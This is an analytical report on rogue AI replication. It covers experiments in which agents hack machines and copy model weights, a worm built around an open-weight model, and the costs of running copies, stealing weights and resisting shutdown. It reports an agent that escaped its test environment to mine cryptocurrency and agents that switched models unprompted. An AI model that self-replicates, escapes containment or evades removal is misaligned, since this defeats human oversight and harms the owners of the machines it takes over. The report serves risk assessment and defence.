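| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 (15%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 9 of 124 (7%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 16 of 59 (27%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for attackers because fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The Claude and GPT agents installed the larger Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights are secret.

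Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 and produced 29. Hacking soft targets was therefore already routine in 2025, and most of the improvement was in moving a large model and getting it running, a skill that also matters for repairs.

In one demonstration, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India, in two hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. Long chains of copies still break easily. In separate tests, where each stage began from a saved successful copy, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of attempts at the first, second and third stages. At those rates, a single line of copies would complete all three stages about once in a thousand attempts, though many copies trying at once would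 succeed more often.

Palisade also built a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. Real machines with powerful chips and weak security are scarce. The paper says that finding them is probably the main bottleneck, but the researchers did not test that step.

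Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thinks a company with even moderate monitoring would notice the agent transferring 100 gigabytes each time it took over a machine. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. His point is a reason not to call the result machine life, but it offers little reassurance about attackers, who have profited from standard intrusions for decades.

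### A week on stolen computing

In a longer experiment, a team led by the University of Toronto built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They released it 15 times on a sealed network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation.

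The worm got its computing power from the machines it infected. It installed the model on machines with a suitable chip, and on weaker ones it installed a smaller program that sent questions to the model on the stronger machines. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended, which a fixed program couldn't have done.

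The researchers had supplied a good deal beforehand. They seeded the machines with common real-world weaknesses and wrote elaborate software around the model to divide its work into phases, store its discoveries and feed it technical knowledge that small models lack. They deliberately included nothing to help the worm hide, so the runs are poor evidence of how long it would last on a network whose owners were looking for it. Still, this experiment came closest to self-sustaining operation, because for a week the system found computing, copied itself and kept running without having to pay for the computing.

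### Small models on cheap devices

Computers with AI chips are relatively rare, but badly secured household devices are common. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether a model could run on such devices. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), they bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran a Google model across all of them at 0.39 tokens a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words. At that speed, an agent could take days to finish a task that takes minutes on a rented chip.

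In the researchers' full test, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai reached all eight target devices in four of five runs. Freedom Bunker reports two large simplifications. The researchers left network access open, so the model didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device, so it was copying a different model rather than itself, as Claude was in Palisade's test. Models small enough to run on the devices could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

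Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, household devices would be poorly suited to running a capable system. iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports an estimate that more than two million of them, as many as in Kimwolf, a large network of hijacked devices, would supply only as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips.

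### What one copy costs to run

An AI system that doesn't steal computing power has to pay for it. In spring 2026, Air and colleagues put the rental price of one A100 chip, which is enough to run the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, at $1 to $2 an hour. The larger Qwen model needs two H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

The leading open-weight models are much bigger. Suppose one has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The weights alone then fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so they need at least 13 chips, and in practice probably 16, since servers usually come with eight and the model also needs working memory. At the same price per chip, running each system around the clock would cost:

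| System | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on one A100 | $1–2 | $24–48 | $8,800–17,500 |
| Mid-size model on two H100s | $5–8 | $120–192 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Trillion-weight model on 16 H100s | $40–64 | $960–1,536 | $350,000–561,000 |

Income equal to these sums keeps only one copy running. To fund a second copy from its earnings, the system has to earn twice as much, and it also needs a reserve for weeks when work is scarce or a customer doesn't pay.

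In theory, an agent could pay for its chips by doing paid work. OpenAI estimated that its own agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. An agent that matched this rate on similar jobs and charged $150 for each success would earn an average of $69 per attempt. Two or three attempts a day would pay for two H100s, and 14 to 23 a day would pay for 16. One server can run several agents at once, so even 14 to 23 attempts a day is feasible. However, a model small enough to run on two chips would probably succeed less often.

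The harder problem is that customers can run the same model themselves. If the agent needs an hour on two H100s to do a job, a customer who rents the same chips and downloads the model can get it done for $5 to $8. As more people learn this, the price of such work falls toward the cost of the computing, leaving little profit to sustain the system. To keep making a profit, it would need better software around the model than its customers have, or customers who don't know how cheap the work has become.

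An AI system can avoid this competition through crime, because stolen computing is free and fraud doesn't require satisfied customers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers list a model that "scams people for compute credits" among the forms that autonomous replication might take. Breaking the law is unlikely to be an obstacle in itself for a system that attackers build, but each theft or fraud gives somebody a reason to look for the system.

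### Whether agents can earn it

There is far less evidence on whether AI systems can earn money than on whether they can copy themselves. The money tasks in RepliBench are among those that models do best, but they are much simpler than running a business. Running a small shop is a better test, because the agent has to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers for weeks, and its bank balance shows how well it did. Cotra's example from January 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, predates several stronger models.

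At least one AI agent has tried to get money without being told to. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent, built by researchers in China with links to Alibaba, broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. The case is striking for anyone worried about misaligned AI, but it is weak evidence that an agent could cover its own costs, because someone else was paying for the chips.

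Moving money is getting easier for AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute classified over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents make transfers and trades instead of only reading data. This helps a system store and spend its income, but it would still need to find people who will pay it.

Earning money is the least proven of the five abilities for a system that pays for its own computing. No test has shown an agent earning enough to cover its computing costs for months. The Toronto worm avoided those costs by stealing computing power, so its survival depends on a steady supply of vulnerable machines.

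### Repairs, and change over months

Many repairs, such as fixing a crashed server, a full disk or a missing program, take much the same work as setting up a new machine, and models have become good at that. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Faults that build up slowly are more dangerous. If an agent misunderstands a contract or saves a false note about its own finances, nothing crashes, and the agent may base every later decision on the error.

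Notes can also make a system better over time. iXBT describes an experiment in which each copy of a small Qwen model passed on a record of what had worked and failed. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, although the weights stayed the same. The task was narrow and gave quick, clear feedback, while someone running a business may wait months to learn that a decision was wrong.

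If a system lasted for years, its model would also go out of date. Customers would move to better models, and defenders would use better models against it. The simplest remedy is to download a newer open-weight model and keep the old notes and instructions. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, September 2026) reported that agents in a test by the security company Irregular had changed their underlying model unprompted. As long as developers keep releasing open weights, a self-sustaining system can upgrade without paying to train a new model.

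If attackers trained their system to behave in a particular way, it would lose that training when it switched to a new model, and the new model might tend to refuse requests. The system would have to repeat the fine-tuning itself or rely on written instructions that the new model might not follow.

A system would remove that dependence if it trained its own successor, but no test has shown one doing so without people. *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, June 2026) quoted an Anthropic post that described fully autonomous successors as still in the future, and Amodei said much the same at the end of November. Those statements are about frontier models at a company with vast resources. An independent system could attempt something much less ambitious, such as fine-tuning an existing model.

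Cost would not necessarily rule this out. If a hundred copies, each running on two H100s, earned twice their running costs, they could save about $1 million in two to three months. Todd estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 cost about that much. The copies would then have to decide what to train on and judge whether the result was better, without researchers to catch bad ideas. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only at the engineering, suggests that this would be harder than raising the money.

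No test has shown an AI system operating unaided on the open internet for months. The Toronto worm ran for seven days at a time on a sealed network.

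## Could attackers obtain or train such a system, and would they want to?

Even if a model becomes good enough to keep itself running, somebody still has to get hold of it, give it that goal and let it go. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, explained in 2023 how that could happen. Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, argues in steps:

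- Brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person does.
- Such a computer would overtake people, because it could copy itself onto many machines and pool what the copies learn.
- Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and nothing guarantees that those goals will include human welfare.
- Once the recipe is public and the hardware is cheap enough, one person who wants to kill on a huge scale could build such a system and tell it to find a way.

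Bengio thinks the most dangerous system would be one whose main goal is to survive and reproduce. His argument is about superintelligence. The claim about attackers doesn't depend on AI being that capable, though a weaker self-sustaining system would do less damage.

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone wants to do this. Bengio answers that such people are rare and have so far lacked the means, and that a public recipe would change the second fact. If *N* people are able to build the system, and each has a chance *q* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

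P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose *q* is one in ten million. With 10,000 capable people, the chance is 0.1% a year, and with ten million it is 63%. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, and it may be lower among people with the necessary skill, who usually have more to lose. But the chance rises with the number of capable people, which is why the cost and difficulty of building such a system matter so much.

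### What criminals would gain

A criminal gang gains a lot from an AI system that rarely needs supervision, but little from one it doesn't control, because the money such a system spends on its own chips and copies doesn't go to the gang.

Some criminals are already trying to build self-sufficient AI. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions. These told the model to find targets, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, it would take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

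They had stopped supervising the tool but would still receive any proceeds, since mined coins go to whoever set up the mining software. The decoy only recorded the instructions, so nobody outside the gang knows how well the tool works against real targets.

Criminals could still gradually lose control of their system. Investigators can trace the channel a gang uses to send orders, so the gang has a reason to use it as little as possible. A system that needs orders only once a month is close to one that needs none, and it might keep running after the police arrest its owners.

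### What states would gain

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that governments will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. They see two motives. A state could use such an agent to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. A state could also use one as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the state's leaders or cut the state off from the internet. That might appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons.

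A state that wants to coerce an enemy has little reason to give up control of such a system, because a threat works only if the state can call off the attack when the enemy gives in. It has a better reason if it wants a dead hand, a system that retaliates even when nobody is left to give orders, but it would want that system to obey until then. A state therefore has reason to build a system that could survive without its makers but normally obeys them, and the danger is that it will disobey.

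Governments have taken similar risks before. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Dubber and Lazar point out that neither worm could adapt to what it found. They expect an arms race to push states into using AI agents before testing them fully, though they found no public evidence that any state had yet deployed a fully autonomous one.

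Others could also obtain a system that a state built. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon adopted them. States also sometimes work through proxy groups, which may be less careful. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would prevent any of this. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that tried to prove its compliance by disclosing the software flaws its weapons exploit would make those weapons useless.

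### What ideologues would gain

People who want destruction for its own sake, or who think AI ought to replace humanity, have no reason to keep control of an AI system. They want one that nobody can recall. Bengio lists hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychotic episodes among the possible causes.

Some people want to cause mass harm, and some of them have had money and technical skill. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained chemists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. In 2023 an anonymous user told Auto-GPT, an early agent program, to destroy humanity. It ran some web searches and posted a few times on Twitter. The attempt was harmless because the agent was weak, so we can't infer from it what would happen with a strong one.

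### Four ways to get the model

Ideologues are therefore the most likely to release such a system on purpose, but they usually have far fewer resources than states. The resources they need depend on how they get the model.

| Route | Cost | Skill | Delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from the start | Billions of dollars for a frontier model | A large research team | About five years on a budget of $10 million |
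| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Under $1 million, often far less | A few competent engineers | Roughly two to nine months |
| Stealing weights | Unknown | Up to that of a leading intelligence service, or an insider | None |
| Copying a closed model through its outputs | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | A few competent engineers, plus ways round the developer's checks | Months, and longer for skills the closed model withholds |

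### What training from the start would cost

The cost of a training run follows from its compute, the speed of the chips and the rental price:

cost = training compute / (useful operations per chip per hour) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 14 million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $28 million.

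Algorithms have also improved. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 47 in three and a half years, which reduces the $28 million to $0.6 million. At the spring 2026 rental prices given by Air and colleagues, $2.50 to $4 per H100-hour, the cost is between $0.7 million and $1.2 million.

A gang could afford that, but it would be buying a model with a time horizon of three and a half minutes, which has no chance of running itself for a year. The same calculation for other models, before any allowance for better algorithms, looks like this:

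| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 to $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026, open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $10–16 million |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $35–56 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $115–183 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $0.9–1.4 billion |
| Largest run of late 2026, if growth continued at 5x a year | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 billion | $7–11 billion |

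Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the last row is an extrapolation from Grok 4. Developers who own newer chips also pay less per operation than someone renting H100s.

Besides the final training run, a developer pays for staff, data, failed runs and the small experiments used to decide what to do at full scale. DeepSeek put the final training of its V3 model at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The $0.6 million figure also holds only if the attackers already know three and a half years' worth of better methods, some of which companies keep secret. Using 14 million chip-hours in three months would mean renting about 6,400 chips at once, and the provider would probably ask what they were for.

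If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by 35%, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, attackers with $10 million could afford to train the equivalent of a late-2026 frontier model in about five years, at the very end of 2031. By then they could have downloaded something better for free. Kimi K2.5, which is free to download, already scores 148 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4, a former frontier model. Among attackers, only a state has the money to train a frontier model from scratch, and even a state would need a good reason not to start with someone else's weights.

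### Altering an open-weight model

Fine-tuning is by far the easiest route. The developer has already paid for the expensive part of the training, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers of closed models can monitor their users and ban some of them, but that these measures don't work once anyone can run a private copy. People who have the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

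Attackers may have few safeguards to remove. AISI's testers met few refusals from recent open-weight models. Britain's and America's AI institutes later found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking tasks without any resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Attackers might not need to train the model, since they can give it written instructions to keep itself running. Fine-tuning would build that aim into the model, so it wouldn't depend on instructions the agent might lose or misread. But a modest amount of fine-tuning is much better at changing what a model is willing to do than at giving it new abilities. If the best open-weight model can't manage a business for months, fine-tuning by a small group is unlikely to fix that. Attackers who rely on open-weight models have to wait for a developer to release one that is capable enough.

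### Copying a closed model through its outputs

Developers call this distillation. Someone copying a strong model asks it many questions, then trains another model to give similar answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. If each example ran to 10,000 tokens and a closed model cost $25 per million tokens, collecting that many examples from it would cost $200,000.

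Anyone using distillation still needs a model to train, so it is mainly a way to improve an open-weight model. Developers of closed models also watch for it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and that developers now obscure their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Many people believe Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny it.

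A copy may also lack some of the original's skills. Kimi K3 is far worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if closed models refuse requests for help with this, because a copy can't learn a skill from refusals. This limits attackers, since the skills they would want most are the ones that developers guard most closely.

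### Stealing the weights

Only theft removes the delay altogether. It could even put attackers ahead of the public, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and most disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 they judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

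One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A thief could move a trillion-weight model of 1,000 gigabytes in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need 93 days at a megabit per second.

A break-in at OpenAI shows that AI is making theft easier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in July 2026 three researchers from the Indian security company Hacktron used Claude to get into the accounts of people who used OpenAI's community forum, including some OpenAI employees. Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in the forum's software but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team had access to the accounts.

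The job took less than three days, and one of the three estimated that it would have taken him two to three months without AI. They were seeking a reward that OpenAI pays for reporting flaws, and they did not come close to reaching the weights. But attackers often use staff accounts and the email connected to them to begin a deeper intrusion.

Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and might be able to steal the weights. Using a stolen recipe to train a model would still require a huge amount of computing power, which China has and criminals don't. Someone who stole the weights would need only enough chips to run them. An employee with legitimate access could skip most of the hacking and, unlike a government, might want to make the weights public.

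### How far open models trail

The route most attackers would take depends on how long a given ability takes to reach an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead counts back from the day an open model's weights were released to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. He uses an index with a fixed scale from the company Artificial Analysis.

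The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. For hacking skills, there are figures from AISI and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Index used by Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| The same, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
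| CAISI's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already growing again. It had reached 93 days by 3 December, because a month had passed without a better one. The ECI figure may also understate the lag, since the average gap was eight points and the frontier usually takes more than six months to advance that far, at 15 points a year.

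The longer lag on simulated networks matters more for a self-sustaining system. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. If planning was the problem, open models may be furthest behind in the ability a system needs to run unaided for months. However, AISI tested fewer networks than short tasks and considers the network comparison weaker.

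For attackers who rely on open weights, the arrival date is simply the frontier date plus the lag:

| Frontier reaches a working year at 80% | Open weights after 4 months | Open weights after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2029 (doubling every 4 months) | August 2029 | January 2030 |
| March 2031 (doubling every 196 days) | July 2031 | December 2031 |

A time horizon of one working year is an arbitrary threshold, since nobody knows what horizon a self-sustaining system needs. The lag between closed and open models is short compared with the uncertainty about when closed models will reach that point. If closed models can sustain themselves by 2030, open ones will probably follow within about a year, as long as developers keep releasing their best weights. Attackers who can't pay for a server full of chips might have to wait longer, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for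 a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier.

### Whether the lag will last

Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Better defences against distillation would add to the delay. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which are much slower than Nvidia's latest.

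American companies could fill part of the gap. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, though it is about three months behind the best Chinese model. If closed developers slow down as Amodei proposes, open developers could also catch up for a while.

If frontier progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. A model eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's time horizon if horizons double every four months, and a sixteenth if they double every two. Attackers would still get any given ability eight months later, but defenders with access to closed models would have a much larger advantage over them.

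Developers could also stop publishing weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking skills appears to leave out open ones. People disagree about whether that is a mistake. Hugging Face's chief executive points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, while a critic in the same article replies that attackers can change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can. A ban on publishing weights could not recall those already public, so it would only keep attackers from getting better open models than the ones already released.

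### What attackers do now

The evidence so far favours sceptics who doubt that attackers would bother to build a self-sustaining system, because known attackers have nearly always used models trained and run by others.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group had the backing to train or alter its own model, but deceiving someone else's was easier. The drawback of using Claude was that Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts.

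Criminals also prefer to use existing AI models, and stolen access is so cheap that they have little reason to train their own. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google's researchers found stolen access to leading models on sale for up to 97% less than the normal price. Some sellers replace an account for free if the developer blocks it.

The same report, however, describes a step towards independence. Some criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense, so the models' developers can't ban them. People still choose the servers and give the orders, but the arrangement already includes a copy of the weights and stolen computing power, both of which a self-sustaining system needs.

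Outside experts mostly expect AI to make familiar crime cheaper. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois says the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their hacking. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied networks of hijacked devices for years, makes a similar point in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. The Mirai malware, which took much of the American internet offline in 2016, ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt it to each new kind of chip. AI could take over that work. "It's not going to do new stuff," Bailey says, but it would change the economics of attack and defence.

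This record is good evidence about what profit-seeking criminals and spies want, and they will probably still prefer control however much the models improve. It is weaker evidence about what they will do by accident, because until recently no agent was capable enough to keep operating without its owners. It is almost no evidence about ideologues, who don't need to make a profit and would need to succeed only once.

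## Could such a system survive once released?

Whether an AI system survives after its makers release it depends on how fast it makes new copies and how fast other people remove them. Suppose each running copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a share *d* of the copies each day. After *t* days, the number of copies is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

The population grows while *b* is larger than *d* and dies out if *d* stays larger. Mirai, the malware that hijacked household devices in 2016, gives a rough value for *d*. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92% of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, compared with 74% when customers received no warning. If the infections disappeared at a steady rate, the average one lasted five and a half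 days with quarantine and about ten with no warning. To survive on similar devices, an AI system would have to replace each copy at least that quickly.

Slow hardware makes survival difficult. The 15 television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested for Anthropic together produced about 34,000 tokens a day. Each box held only two layers of the model, so losing one box would stop the whole group until the system replaced it. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for every machine it attacked. If one attack takes 90,000 tokens, 15 boxes would need 2.7 days to capture another box. In that time, the group would lose about four boxes at Mirai's slower removal rate, or seven with quarantine.

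The system could get around this by writing an ordinary program to attack every device of the same type, and using the model only for unfamiliar types. It would then spread much as existing malware does. Badly secured hardware is common, and the Kimwolf botnet has hijacked more than two million devices.

### Why nobody could simply switch it off

*Rogue replication* is the usual name for an AI system copying itself, obtaining computing power and evading shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this would be hard to stop because no single organisation has authority over all the machines involved. A company that deploys agents can limit the number of copies and their total spending in advance, but attackers who want their system to spread would leave those limits out.

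Authorities could still attack what the system depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five dependencies for an AI system operating worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Its mildest measures are closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using other AI systems against the rogue one. Stronger measures include shutting down parts of the network and denying access to computing. The last level is cutting off power and industrial production, which Gruetzemacher reserves for threats to humanity's existence because the shutdown itself could be catastrophic.

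A small population of AI systems would have some protection, because no government would switch off the internet to stop a few hundred AI fraudsters. It would have to find and remove them one by one. Governments would accept stronger measures against a population that did more damage.

Removing every running copy might not be enough either. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures end. Attackers who built their system on an open-weight model could also release it again if they kept their instructions and any fine-tuned files.

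Governments have begun to rehearse such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Even so, Gruetzemacher finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

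An AI system could bring in enough money to run many copies of itself at once. Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, thought an agent might cover its running costs with legitimate work, because small payments add up when it works nonstop and a single reward for reporting a software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Crime pays far more, with the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million by his estimate. At spring 2026 rental prices, one such payment would run 9 to 14 copies of a trillion-weight model for a year.

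Rohlf also cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. That sum would pay to run about 1,100 to 2,900 copies, but this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. North Korea's hackers are protected by a state. An AI system would have to hide the money's origin by itself and rent between 17,000 and 46,000 chips without any provider looking closely at who the customer was.

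### Why it might not last

Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described Palisade's agent as a computer worm that can plan. A large model is easier to notice than an ordinary worm, though. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science, and would take over two and a half hours to copy on a 100-megabit connection. In the same article, Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too much hardware.

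Anthropic's device experiment had the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the test without help, takes up more than a terabyte. The other models could query a larger model but did not use its help effectively.

Model size is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The smaller Qwen model that matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests runs on consumer-grade hardware, as Air and colleagues point out. A new copy could also download an open-weight model from a public website. This still takes time and bandwidth, but it looks less suspicious than pulling the model across a victim's network from another infected machine, because many legitimate developers download models the same way.

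On rented servers, *d* is largely the rate at which companies cut off customers, since a cloud provider can close an account and a payment firm can freeze one. Companies have little reason to cut off an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody. An agent that pays with the proceeds of fraud has to find new accounts faster than investigators close the old ones. Keeping access to machines was one of the skills that models lacked in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests.

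Crime also attracts police and security researchers. Rohlf doubts that the threat of arrest would deter an AI agent, since "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". But investigators can still seize the money and delete the copies that the system needs to survive. Rohlf notes that an agent could calculate exactly how long its resources would last and switch to cheaper, less accurate computing to stretch them. It would then make more mistakes.

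Rohlf's strongest evidence is the decline of computer worms. Until the 2010s, worms regularly swept the internet, and some early ones reached more than a tenth of all connected machines within hours. He gives several reasons why they became rarer:

- People who found powerful software flaws increasingly saved them for spying, sabotage or crime.
- Software became harder to exploit, and owners installed security patches sooner.
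- The internet came to contain a wider mix of systems.
- Defenders learned to detect outbreaks and cut off their communications while they were happening.
- Attackers came to prefer stealth to the conspicuous patterns that worms produce.

AI has weakened some of these defences more than others. The Toronto worm of Guan and colleagues worked out a different attack for each Linux, Windows or small connected device, so variety now protects a network less well. On machines with newly published flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, so owners have less time to install patches. But defenders can still detect a worm by the noise it makes and then cut off the outbreak.

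Rohlf expects AI to help defenders considerably and attackers only slightly. Evidence from the autumn is mixed. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. American agencies told organisations to patch them at once or take their systems offline. Defenders can find flaws quickly, but protection depends on the owners of millions of machines acting on the warning. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited was available months before either worm appeared.

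His conclusion that replication was very unlikely in the short to medium term also rested on the weakness of AI in 2024. He wrote that no model could then find and exploit flaws well enough to spread, or earn and allocate money by itself. Palisade's and Toronto's results show that the first limit largely no longer applies, at least for poorly defended machines, but models still can't earn and allocate money by themselves.

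### A week on a network with no defenders

The Toronto worm is the most direct test of how such a system might spread, but its main runs did not test whether it could run on stolen chips. The researchers had too few chips to give every simulated network its own, so they ran the language model on their own shared pool throughout. When the worm captured a machine meant to have a chip, it started more copies, but those still relied on the shared pool. Cleaning the captured machines that were supposed to run the model would therefore not have stopped the worm.

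Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. On real chips, the worm installed its model, started it and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. This is good evidence that the worm could use stolen computing power, but it does not show that the worm would have lasted the full seven days if it had depended on it.

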